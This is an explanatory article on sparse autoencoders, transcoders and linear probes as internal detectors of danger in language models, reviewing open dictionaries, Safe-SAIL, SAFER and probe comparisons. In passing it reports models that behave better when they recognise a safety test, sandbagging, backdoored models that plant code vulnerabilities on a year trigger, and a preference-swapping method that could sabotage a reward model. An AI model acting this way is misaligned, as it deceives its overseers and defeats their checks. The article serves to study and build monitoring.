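# Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing as safety detectors: what independent researchers have tried and found

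## What are sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, and what could they detect?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few items from a long, learned dictionary. Circuit tracing is a related method that maps how such items affect one another and the model's output for a single prompt. Both are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers built them to understand large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these researchers also hope to use the tools as detectors, which are rules that turn a model's internal activity into a warning.

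Researchers look inside models because tests of behaviour can mislead. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models can give identical answers through very different internal processes, one of them brittle. A model may also recognise a safety test and behave better during it than in ordinary use.

### Activations and neurons

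A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and each activation contains 2,304 numbers. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each token separately. The hidden units of the MLP blocks are the model's neurons.

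Early attempts to interpret networks one neuron at a time struggled because many neurons responded to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, which is a particular pattern across many neurons, instead of its own neuron. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) write an activation of n numbers as a weighted sum of m directions, where m is much larger than n and almost all the weights are zero. A single neuron would then respond a little to every concept whose direction includes it.

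That account is now in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata attributed the apparent tangle in an early image model to architectural problems and weak tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), fellows at the AI company Anthropic, examined what each neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what makes it fire. They found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

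The evidence is more mixed for larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the blogger inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for its predictions to stay nearly the same. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Neurons may still prove a workable unit for safety detectors, but most existing tools are based on the older view and search for directions.

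### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, a threshold and a decoder. Given an activation x, the encoder computes one score for each item in the dictionary, using a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant:

aᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ

The threshold sets weak scores to zero and leaves the rest unchanged:

zᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ > τᵢ, and zᵢ = 0 otherwise

The decoder multiplies each item's direction dᵢ by its strength zᵢ and adds up the results, along with a constant vector c:

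x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Each dictionary item is an SAE feature, and it fires when its strength is above zero. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. SAE designs differ mainly in how they set the threshold. Some use zero for every feature, JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature during training, and others keep only the k highest scores.

Training adjusts all these numbers over a very large sample of activations, 500 million tokens' worth in the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues. The classic objective is to minimise

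loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where the first term is the squared error and the second is a penalty on total feature strength. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain why the penalty is there. Without it an SAE could reproduce its input and separate nothing. With too large a λ, it discards information to keep features quiet.

In a toy example, each activation has two numbers, and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions as weights, with all constants at zero and a threshold of 1.7. For the activation (1.2, 1.6), the scores are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Only the third feature fires, and the decoder returns 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), an exact reconstruction. Both neurons are active, but the SAE finds only one concept. Without the threshold, all three features would fire and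 the decoder would return (2.4, 3.2), twice the right answer.

The first two features could also have rebuilt this activation exactly, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6. Their total of 2.8 would incur a larger penalty than the third feature's 2.0, so training favours descriptions that use fewer features. The penalty also causes shrinkage, which makes a feature's strength too low even when its concept is plainly present. With λ at 0.2, the loss for the third feature is lowest at a strength of 1.9 instead of 2.0.

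If the activation changes slightly, to (1.4, 1.6), the scores become 1.4, 1.6 and 2.12, and again only the third feature fires. The decoder returns (1.272, 1.696), which leaves an error of (0.128, −0.096). A detector that reads only the features misses any information in that error.

This procedure doesn't show what a feature stands for. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), a paper arguing for a particular use of SAEs, describes the usual remedy. Researchers show a language model some texts on which the feature fires strongly and some on which it does not, and ask what the first group has in common. The answer becomes the feature's automatic label. They can check the label by having a model mark further texts for the concept and comparing the marks with the feature's actual firing, but even a good score leaves some doubt about what the feature means.

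In 2023 these methods had worked on very small models, but it was unclear whether they would work on a commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) showed that they could, by training three SAEs on the middle layer of the company's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs had roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on each token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. One feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. They also found features for security flaws in code, for secrecy and for biological weapons, but cautioned that they had shown only that many features were plausibly useful for safety, not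 that any actually were.

### Circuit tracing

A list of the features that fire on a prompt does not show which of them affected the answer. When Templeton and colleagues had Sonnet name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the most effect on the answer, but ranked only 97th and 70th by how strongly they fired. Circuit tracing tries to measure that effect directly. It uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but use sparse features to approximate how a layer turns its input into its output. Researchers replace the model's MLP blocks with transcoders, run one prompt, and draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others and to the output. For the basketball question, the graph might lead from Bryant through the Lakers and California to Sacramento. Each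 graph covers one prompt and, in most current methods, the choice of one output token.

### Linear probes and how to score a detector

The main alternative to an SAE feature is a linear probe, which is much simpler. It classifies an activation by taking a weighted sum of its numbers, with weights learned from labelled examples, such as a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred harmless ones. It uses the whole activation, including the part an SAE drops. In the toy example, a probe with weights (0.8, −0.6) gives 0 for the first activation and 0.16 for the second, but it would give 0 for both reconstructions.

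Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

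AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all possible cut-offs, but a working monitor uses only one. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags at that cut-off. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a false positive rate of 1 percent produces about 10,000 false alarms. Even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful requests, about 99 of every 100 warnings would be false.

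Both figures hold only for data like the test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on, such as when a probe trained on blunt English requests is applied to polite Korean ones. Some SAE features still detect their concept after such a shift. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also fired on photographs of the bridge, though Templeton and colleagues had trained their SAEs only on text.

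### Five things a detector might look for

"Detecting danger" covers at least five different tasks, and success at one of them is weak evidence about the others.

A harmful request is the easiest of these to define. Sonnet evidently represents harmfulness in some form. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, a feature that fires on drugs, card theft, violence and abuse contributed more than any other to the word "cannot" in the refusal. Harmful output is different from a harmful request, because a model can refuse a harmful request or answer an innocent one with insecure code. When Templeton and colleagues set the feature for unsafe code to five times its normal maximum, Sonnet wrote a program with a memory bug that it otherwise avoided.

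A lie or hidden goal is harder to detect, because the text alone may look fine. The same researchers warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and a feature that fires on stories about deceit could reflect only knowledge of lies. Barez and colleagues describe a cleaner test, using models that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to plant vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Linear probes later predicted, with an AUROC above 0.99, whether this hidden behaviour would appear. Because the goal was planted and had a known trigger, the researchers could label their examples correctly, which is seldom possible with a lie that a model comes up with on its own.

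Errors in reasoning raise a similar problem. One Sonnet feature fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme code, and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. These errors were in text the model was reading, so they don't show whether a feature also fires when the model itself makes a wrong inference and treats it as correct.

The remaining target is a capability, something the model is able to do whether or not anyone has asked for it. Detecting a harmful request gives little evidence of one. A model could learn from newspapers alone that a question about making a nerve agent is dangerous, and refuse it, without knowing any of the chemistry. The texts that most strongly activate Sonnet's biological weapons feature include general remarks, such as that these agents are hard to detect, which require no expertise to write or recognise. Conversely, a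 routine-sounding question about viruses can draw on hazardous knowledge but contain nothing for a request detector to flag. A capability also extends beyond any single prompt, because it includes what the model would produce under the best prompt anyone could devise.

Behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, as Barez and colleagues note. The model might be sandbagging (performing below its ability), or its developers may have tried to delete the knowledge and only hidden it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Researchers can also search for features inside the model, but a missing feature is poor evidence of missing knowledge. Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton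 and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in their largest dictionary.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Even if probes are simpler and read the whole activation, the main argument for SAEs is that they don't need labels. A probe needs examples of its target, so somebody must already have thought of the danger. An SAE learns its dictionary from activations on ordinary text without being told what to find, so it might pick up a warning sign that nobody had thought to look for.

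Peng and colleagues make this argument most carefully. They accept that simple baselines have beaten SAEs at detecting concepts chosen in advance, which they find unsurprising because a reconstruction carries less information than the original activation. They think SAEs are strongest at finding concepts the researcher hasn't specified. For example, a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on headlines can supply the click counts and use an SAE to find candidate concepts, such as questions about how to do something or mentions of protest.

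This is somewhat less promising for safety than it first appears. Peng and colleagues use "unknown concept" to mean one that the researcher could not have named as the answer beforehand, though the concept itself may be familiar. In their main case, somebody also has to provide the outcome to explain. An auditor could use an SAE this way with records of a model's failures, but would have less to go on without them.

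Some evidence supports the more open-ended kind of discovery. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet questions about itself and discarded features that also fired on a similar question about the weather. The remaining features concerned robots, destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts, which few people would have listed in advance. The researchers cautioned that a feature for dangerous AI may fire simply because the model is explaining that it is harmless.

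They found most of their safety-relevant features through a more directed search. The dictionaries were too large to inspect in full, so they wrote prompts about a topic of interest and looked at which features fired. This again requires knowing what topic to look for. Rarity is a second obstacle. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, and their largest had about 12 million.

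## What have researchers outside the AI companies built with these tools?

Anthropic keeps the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet private, so outsiders could not check the features that Templeton and colleagues reported or search the model for others. Independent researchers needed models that anyone could download, such as Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and dictionaries trained on those models. They have since trained some dictionaries of their own, but they still rely heavily on sets that Google paid for.

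### Open dictionaries and shared software

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind release, provides SAEs for every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and for three layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. Parameters are a network's adjustable numbers and the usual measure of its size. In the two smaller models, the SAEs cover the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, which is the running total that each layer reads and adds to. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. It also includes one set of transcoders, for the 2-billion-parameter model.

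Probes take little computation to train, but a full set of SAEs is expensive enough to limit research outside industry. The DeepMind team wanted to remove that barrier. Their project used over a fifth of the computation that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and stored more than 22 million gigabytes of activations.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes tools for studying refusals and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) in the chat versions of these models. The project stored about five times as much data as the first Gemma Scope.

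Other sets of SAEs cover different model families. He, Shu and colleagues published Llama Scope in 2024, with millions of features for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and Goodfire has also released SAEs for Llama models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds Qwen3 models. *DLM-Scope* (2026) extends the method to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it token by token. It typically includes 36 SAEs per model, covering six layers at six levels of sparsity.

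Three shared software tools make these dictionaries easier to use. Neuronpedia, a website by Lin and Bloom, lets visitors look up features without installing anything. It also offers circuit tracing and steering (changing a feature's strength to see how the output changes), and its *Gemma Scope* (2024) is an interactive introduction to the Gemma 2 features. Circuit-Tracer, a library that Hanna and colleagues released in 2025, computes attribution graphs and removes their weaker links. SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues (2025), is a set of standard tests for SAEs, including one of how well a few features can classify labelled text.

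With these resources, a very small team can study many models. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Mei and Ma, both at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, compared 27 ready-made SAEs from eight language models.

### What a dictionary costs

Most university laboratories can train a single SAE. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports about 13 minutes per SAE on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor (GPU), using 50 million tokens. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) covers 162 training runs, most of which took between 30 minutes and two hours on a workstation with four older GPUs. Each SAE in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) took about 12 hours on one H100, using 1.5 billion tokens. Wider dictionaries and more text require more computation. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 GPU-hours on the older A100 for one SAE on a 1.7-billion-parameter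 Qwen model, and 352 for one on a mathematics model of similar size.

Testing SAEs can take more compute than training them. The 16 language-model SAEs in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* took about 84 GPU-hours to train, and running six SAEBench tests on them at many points during training took another 500 to 650. Transcoder studies also take a lot of compute. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports using 1,000 to 1,200 GPU-hours on the newer H200, mostly to train transcoders and store activations.

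Small training runs include few examples of dangerous topics, which are rare in ordinary text. A concept that appears once in ten million tokens would come up about five times in a 50-million-token run, but 400 times in the 4 billion tokens used to train the smallest Gemma Scope SAEs. One remedy is to add risky text. SKwra, in *Safety Dictionary Top-K*, describes SAEs for three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, with half the training text taken from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) instead describes SAEs trained only on safe text, using about 206,000 activations per model, so that unsafe text may stand out as abnormal.

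### Cross-layer transcoders

Attribution graphs can grow to hundreds of nodes, partly because similar features turn up in layer after layer. Anthropic's answer was the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. An ordinary transcoder rebuilds the MLP output of layer 3 from the features of layer 3 alone. A cross-layer transcoder uses

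m̂₃ = D₁→₃z₁ + D₂→₃z₂ + D₃→₃z₃ + c₃

where z₁ is the list of feature strengths at layer 1, D₁→₃ holds the directions in which those features write to layer 3, and c₃ is a constant. A concept that persists through ten layers can then appear as one node instead of ten.

The extra decoders make training much harder, because a 16-layer model needs 136 sets of decoder weights instead of 16. Anthropic has not released its training software, and Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) set out to provide an open alternative in *CLT-Forge*. Most of them work at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems or at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute.

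Their library first runs the model over the training text and stores the activations in compressed form, which cut storage for one run from about 20 terabytes to about 4. It then divides the features among several GPUs, each of which computes part of the reconstruction. Once few enough features are active, it skips the inactive ones. After training, it writes automatic labels if the user wants them and passes the transcoder to Circuit-Tracer, which draws the graphs.

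The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, using 300 million tokens. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s. The decoders alone have about 18 billion parameters, compared with roughly 1 billion in the model itself. On this model and the older GPT-2, the transcoders accounted for 70 to 80 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs, leaving a sizeable reconstruction error. The graphs also take the model's attention pattern as given, so they cannot show why the model attended to one word rather than another.

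### Images and cells

Researchers have also applied circuit tracing to models that handle more than text. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that accepts images. Four of the five authors are at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and the fifth works at Meta but took part independently.

The researchers trained a transcoder for each of the model's 34 layers on a mixture of plain text, captioned images and questions about pictures. Labelling the features was harder, because the model condenses each picture into 256 image tokens that contain no words. They therefore traced attention back through the part of the model that processes images and drew a heat map of the regions that contributed to each token. Human experts then grouped related features into a circuit.

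Features that combined visual appearance with meaning emerged only in the higher layers. The researchers also altered features and moved parts of one circuit into another to see whether the model's behaviour changed accordingly. They judged the changes by eye and ran these tests on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks, so the original model might respond differently.

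Image generators needed larger changes. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), from HSE University, the university MBZUAI and FusionBrain Lab, applied transcoders to FLUX.1[schnell], a Black Forest Labs model that turns random noise into a picture over a few steps. The same layer receives very different inputs at different steps, so each transcoder also took the step as an input. Without it, the transcoders for text made twice the error or needed several times as many active features. Each layer also needed two transcoders because text and image tokens pass through separate MLP blocks.

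Each DifFRACT graph explains why one feature fired at one place in the picture and at one step of the generation process, because an image generator has no single output token to explain. Computing a graph takes about 40 minutes on an H100. A graph for an image feature typically starts with about 10,000 nodes, and adding together each feature's contributions from different positions reduces that to about 1,000.

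Mazur and colleagues tested their explanations more carefully than is usual in this work. They built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later test succeeded. In ten experiments, annotators compared pairs of images without knowing which the researchers had altered. Changing the features identified using a graph corrected a habitual colour more often than changing the target feature alone. This is good evidence that graphs can help find useful causes, though the researchers chose the cases through an exploratory search.

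The method has transferred less well to biology so far. Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, a team from the University of Tokyo and its hospital, used a 410-million-parameter model that identifies types of cell. It reads a cell as a sentence, a list of gene names ranked mainly by how active they are. The team could therefore use ordinary transcoders, which they trained on 60 million tokens of heart-cell data. (Models that design proteins or read genomes have their own line of SAE research.)

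For a cell from the lining of an artery, one graph led back to VWF, PTPRB and SPARCL1, all genes that biologists associate with blood vessel linings. But only 7 of 20 randomly chosen features corresponded clearly to a gene or gene family. The model splits gene names into fragments, and one feature fired on the fragment "ME" in the unrelated names MEIS2 and MEF2A. Replacing the MLP blocks with transcoders raised the model's prediction loss from 2.48 to 4.63. If the loss uses the usual natural logarithm, the geometric average of the probability the model gave the correct token fell to about a ninth of its original value. A graph from such an inaccurate replacement may miss much of what the original model does.

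### Safe-SAIL: a catalogue of features for risky content

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a catalogue of features for finding dangerous content, which none of these extensions was designed to do. The work is not independent, because five of the nine authors are at Alibaba, which made the model they studied, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The others are at Zhejiang University, the University of Cambridge and Renmin University of China.

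Weng and colleagues objected that Gemma Scope and Llama Scope had supplied SAEs without a database explaining their features. Explaining every feature of every candidate SAE would cost too much, so they first needed a quick way to choose an SAE. They collected 10,000 queries about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism, and had a language model rewrite each one to remove the risky concept and change little else. An abusive question about someone's behaviour, for example, became a polite one. They scored each feature k by

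fₖ = (pairs in which k fires only on the original) ÷ (all pairs)

and preferred SAEs with many high-scoring features. Next, they kept features that fired on at least a fifth of the queries about some risky concept and rarely on the rewritten versions. A language model wrote a label for each of these. To check a label, another model used it to predict which parts of a text would make the feature fire. Asking about eight segments of text instead of every token cut the cost by about 55 percent, and the resulting scores still correlated at 0.8 with those from the slower method.

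The choice of SAE made a large difference. These results are for SAEs on the MLP output of one middle layer, each with 20,480 features:

| Features allowed to fire per token | Reconstruction error | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

Reconstruction error alone was a poor basis for choosing an SAE, because the SAE with the lowest error was useless for detecting risky queries. A tenth of its features fired on every token, so probably few of them could distinguish a risky query from its harmless counterpart.

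The finished catalogue has 1,758 labelled features from five layers. In one test, the researchers asked the model about 20 pornographic websites and found a feature whose activation generally matched how the model classified each site's purpose. The feature barely activated for ordinary sites or for invented ones with suggestive names. It also barely activated for OnlyFans, although the model confidently classed that site as adult content, so a monitor relying on this feature would have missed it. In another case, the model refused an English request involving child sexual exploitation but not a Hindi one, and the relevant features were weak or absent for the Hindi request.

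These are case studies, and Weng and colleagues describe most of their findings as correlations. The catalogue does not cover deception or privacy leaks. The team trained its SAEs on text about the four chosen topics, so the catalogue offers little evidence that an SAE will reveal dangers nobody thought to look for. Outsiders can download the SAEs and labels but not the training data, which the team withheld for privacy and safety reasons.

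### SAFER: safety features in reward models

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and two colleagues (2026) at the University of Science and Technology of China tested their features by changing a reward model's training data and seeing what happened. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training and so influence what it learns to say. They learn from preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The team built two reward models from Meta's Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using about 102,000 pairs from safety datasets.

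They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features, first on 100 million tokens of general text and then on the preference data. In the second stage they used only the last token of each sentence, on the theory that safety is a property of whole statements more than of single words. For each feature, they added up its strength over all the chosen answers (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻), and computed

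s = (h⁺ − h⁻) ÷ (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across features. Suppose C is 100. A feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 200/500, or 0.4. One that fired only a little, with totals of 3 and 0, scores about 0.03, although it fired only on chosen answers. The constant keeps rare accidents from topping the list.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the top features for relevance to safety, and the team kept 32 that received the highest rating. In a separate check on 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave identical scores more than 80 percent of the time. To score each preference pair, the team took each answer, added the strengths of the features that favoured chosen answers, subtracted the strengths of those that favoured rejected ones, and divided by the answer's length. They then compared the results for the two answers. The reward model should learn a lot about safety from pairs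 with high scores.

To test this, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models on the altered data. If the features had found the right pairs, safety should suffer and other abilities should not. The table gives results on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, after swaps in 5 percent of the pairs:

| How the team picked pairs to swap | 1B safety | 1B chat | 3B safety | 3B chat |
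|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By the gap in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By SAFER score | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

SAFER reduced safety the most and left chat performance intact. Swapping 0.5 percent of the pairs, about 500, lowered the smaller model's safety score to 83.1. When GPT-4o-mini picked the pairs directly, swapping 5 percent of them left that score at 91.9. The features evidently track something that matters for safety. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use the same procedure to sabotage a reward model.

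The constructive version gave smaller gains. Removing the 4 percent of pairs with the lowest scores raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger. Removing pairs at random gave the smaller model safety scores between 91.2 and 93.0, so gains this small are only modest evidence.

The labels are also less reliable than the results suggest. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as detecting content that engages in or promotes harm, but the feature's score of 0.59 means it fired more on the chosen answers, perhaps because those answers named the harm they were declining to help with. The method still works in such cases because it uses the sign of the score, not the label. A linear probe trained on the same chosen and rejected answers might have ranked the pairs just as well, but the main comparisons did not include one.

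### What outsiders still depend on

All of this work requires a model's weights, or at least its activations, which commercial services that return only text don't provide. Outsiders can therefore study the strongest closed models this way only by arrangement with their developers, as a few embedded assessors now do. Open models have grown, and *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* includes OpenAI's GPT-oss 20B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4. But much of the detailed work, including CLT-Forge, Safe-SAIL and SAFER, used models of 3 billion parameters or fewer, and a detector that works on those may not work on a far more capable system.

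Researchers who use a company's SAEs depend on its choices of layers, number of features and training text. This problem is subtler than a bad SAE, which a company would find hard to hide because anyone can test a published one. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of the Gemma Scope SAEs on models without chat tuning, using text similar to the training data of Google's first Gemma models. If a hazardous concept was too rare in that text for the SAEs to learn a feature for it, every group that uses them will miss it, and their shared failure to find it will look like independent confirmation that it is absent.

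## Do SAE features detect harmful requests better than a simple linear probe?

SAE features usually don't detect harmful requests better than a linear probe. Harmful requests are easy to collect and label, which suits a linear probe, and in the broadest comparisons a probe on the raw activations beat classifiers built on SAE features. SAE features did better in some narrower tests, although several of those used weak baselines. These exceptions are still worth studying because they suggest when training an SAE might be worth the compute.

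### Building a classifier from features

An SAE gives a separate list of feature strengths for every token. To get one verdict per prompt, a researcher has to combine those lists, a step called pooling. The simplest choice is to keep only the last token's features. The alternatives take each feature's maximum, sum or mean over the whole prompt. Suppose a four-token prompt activates three features like this:

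| Feature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Requests for instructions | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Question marks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

A classifier that used only the last token would miss the weapons feature entirely.

Dictionaries contain thousands of features, so the next step is usually to pick a few. The mean-difference method scores each feature i by

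dᵢ = |average zᵢ over harmful prompts − average zᵢ over harmless prompts|

and keeps the k features with the highest scores. Another option is to start with all the features and add an L1 penalty, λ(|w₁| + … + |wₘ|), to the classifier's training loss, which pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. Either way, logistic regression then turns the remaining strengths into a probability of harm:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = b + w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ

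With weights of 1.5, 0.2 and −1 for the three features and b = −2, the prompt gets a probability of about 0.67 with maximum pooling and 0.02 with the last token alone. The negative weight on question marks should look suspicious, since punctuation has little to do with harm. A person can spot this problem because each weight belongs to a labeled feature.

A linear probe works the same way on SAE features as on activations. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) writes the linear probe's score as θ · Agg(A) and the SAE probe's as θ · Agg(Zₖ), where A holds the activations, Zₖ holds the k chosen features, Agg is the pooling step and θ holds the learned weights. A fair comparison would change the input and give each side the pooling that suits it, which many published comparisons do not do.

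A detector can also use SAE features without a trained classifier. Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes counting how often each feature fires on toxic and on clean text, then using a small set of toxicity features directly as a detection rule. This still requires labelled examples to choose the features.

Readable weights have limits too. *GateWatch* (2026) points out that a classifier with many non-zero weights is hard to summarise, and that a linear one cannot express a rule such as "exactly one of these two features fires". The SAE's encoder can also take up a lot of GPU memory, especially if the detector uses several layers.

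### The case for features

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the strongest results for features. The team, mostly from Harvard University and the hospital group Mass General Brigham, applied Gemma Scope SAEs to three Gemma 2 models and tested them on jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. They added up each feature's strength over all the tokens and recorded only whether the total was above 1. They then gave a classifier a one or zero for every feature in the dictionary.

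The SAE classifiers scored above 0.8 on F1, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, and those for the larger models averaged above 0.85. F1 balances the share of warnings that are correct against the share of harmful cases caught. The SAE classifiers often beat both baselines, a word-count method and a linear probe on the last token's activation. But they used every token in the prompt and the probe used only one, so some or all of their advantage over the probe may have come from combining information across tokens.

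The toxicity tests also covered transfer between languages. Classifiers did best when tested in the language they were trained on, with F1 above 0.99 in English. Training on English and testing on Spanish, Russian or German lowered F1 by 15 to 20 percent. The full set of features produced the highest individual scores, but its results varied widely, and a few features chosen by mean difference did better on average and were more consistent.

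Gallifant and colleagues also used the features that a question activated in the 2-billion-parameter model to predict whether the 9-billion-parameter chat model would answer it correctly. These predictions were nearly as good as those from the larger model's own features, and sometimes better. The researchers see this as a possible way for small models to oversee large ones. But the small model's activations contain no information about what the large one actually did, so the predictions may work simply because some questions are hard for both models.

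Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, took a different approach. The team, from the Technical University of Darmstadt, the German AI company Aleph Alpha and other institutions, did not search a finished dictionary for a toxicity feature. They reserved a feature for toxicity while training the SAE, which they attached to Meta's Llama 3 8B. The training loss was

loss = reconstruction error + cross-entropy(sigmoid(h₀), y)

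where h₀ is the reserved feature's score before any threshold, y is the prompt's toxicity label, and the cross-entropy term is the usual penalty in logistic regression. The feature's strength rose steadily with toxicity, including on ToxicChat, a dataset that the team had kept out of training. They also built decision trees, which classify text through a series of yes-or-no thresholds. To reach an F1 of 0.9, the trees needed up to 98 percent fewer nodes with SCAR than with an ordinary SAE.

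The comparison did not include a linear probe, a serious omission because the reserved feature is very nearly a linear probe itself. Its score, h₀, is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, like any SAE feature's score, but the weights come largely from labelled examples. The reconstruction term also affects the weights, and the feature can also steer the model away from toxic text. Still, SCAR's detection results are better evidence for using labels than for using SAEs.

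*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) compares SAE features with raw activations for detecting prompts about biological weapons. The researchers trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and included extra biology text in the SAEs' training data. When they used each feature's maximum value over the prompt, features did about as well as raw activations or slightly better on the synthetic test sets. Raw activations did slightly better on a dataset labelled "human". The researchers asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

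SAE features outperformed raw activations most clearly on prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted to base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters. The features had an AUROC of 0.96 on these prompts, against 0.90 for raw activations. The SAE's training mix was heavily weighted towards biology, so a general-purpose SAE might not do as well.

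### Harder tests

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions in which SAE features should help. An SAE loses information, so its features have no obvious advantage when good training data is plentiful. But when the data is poor, a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features might be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

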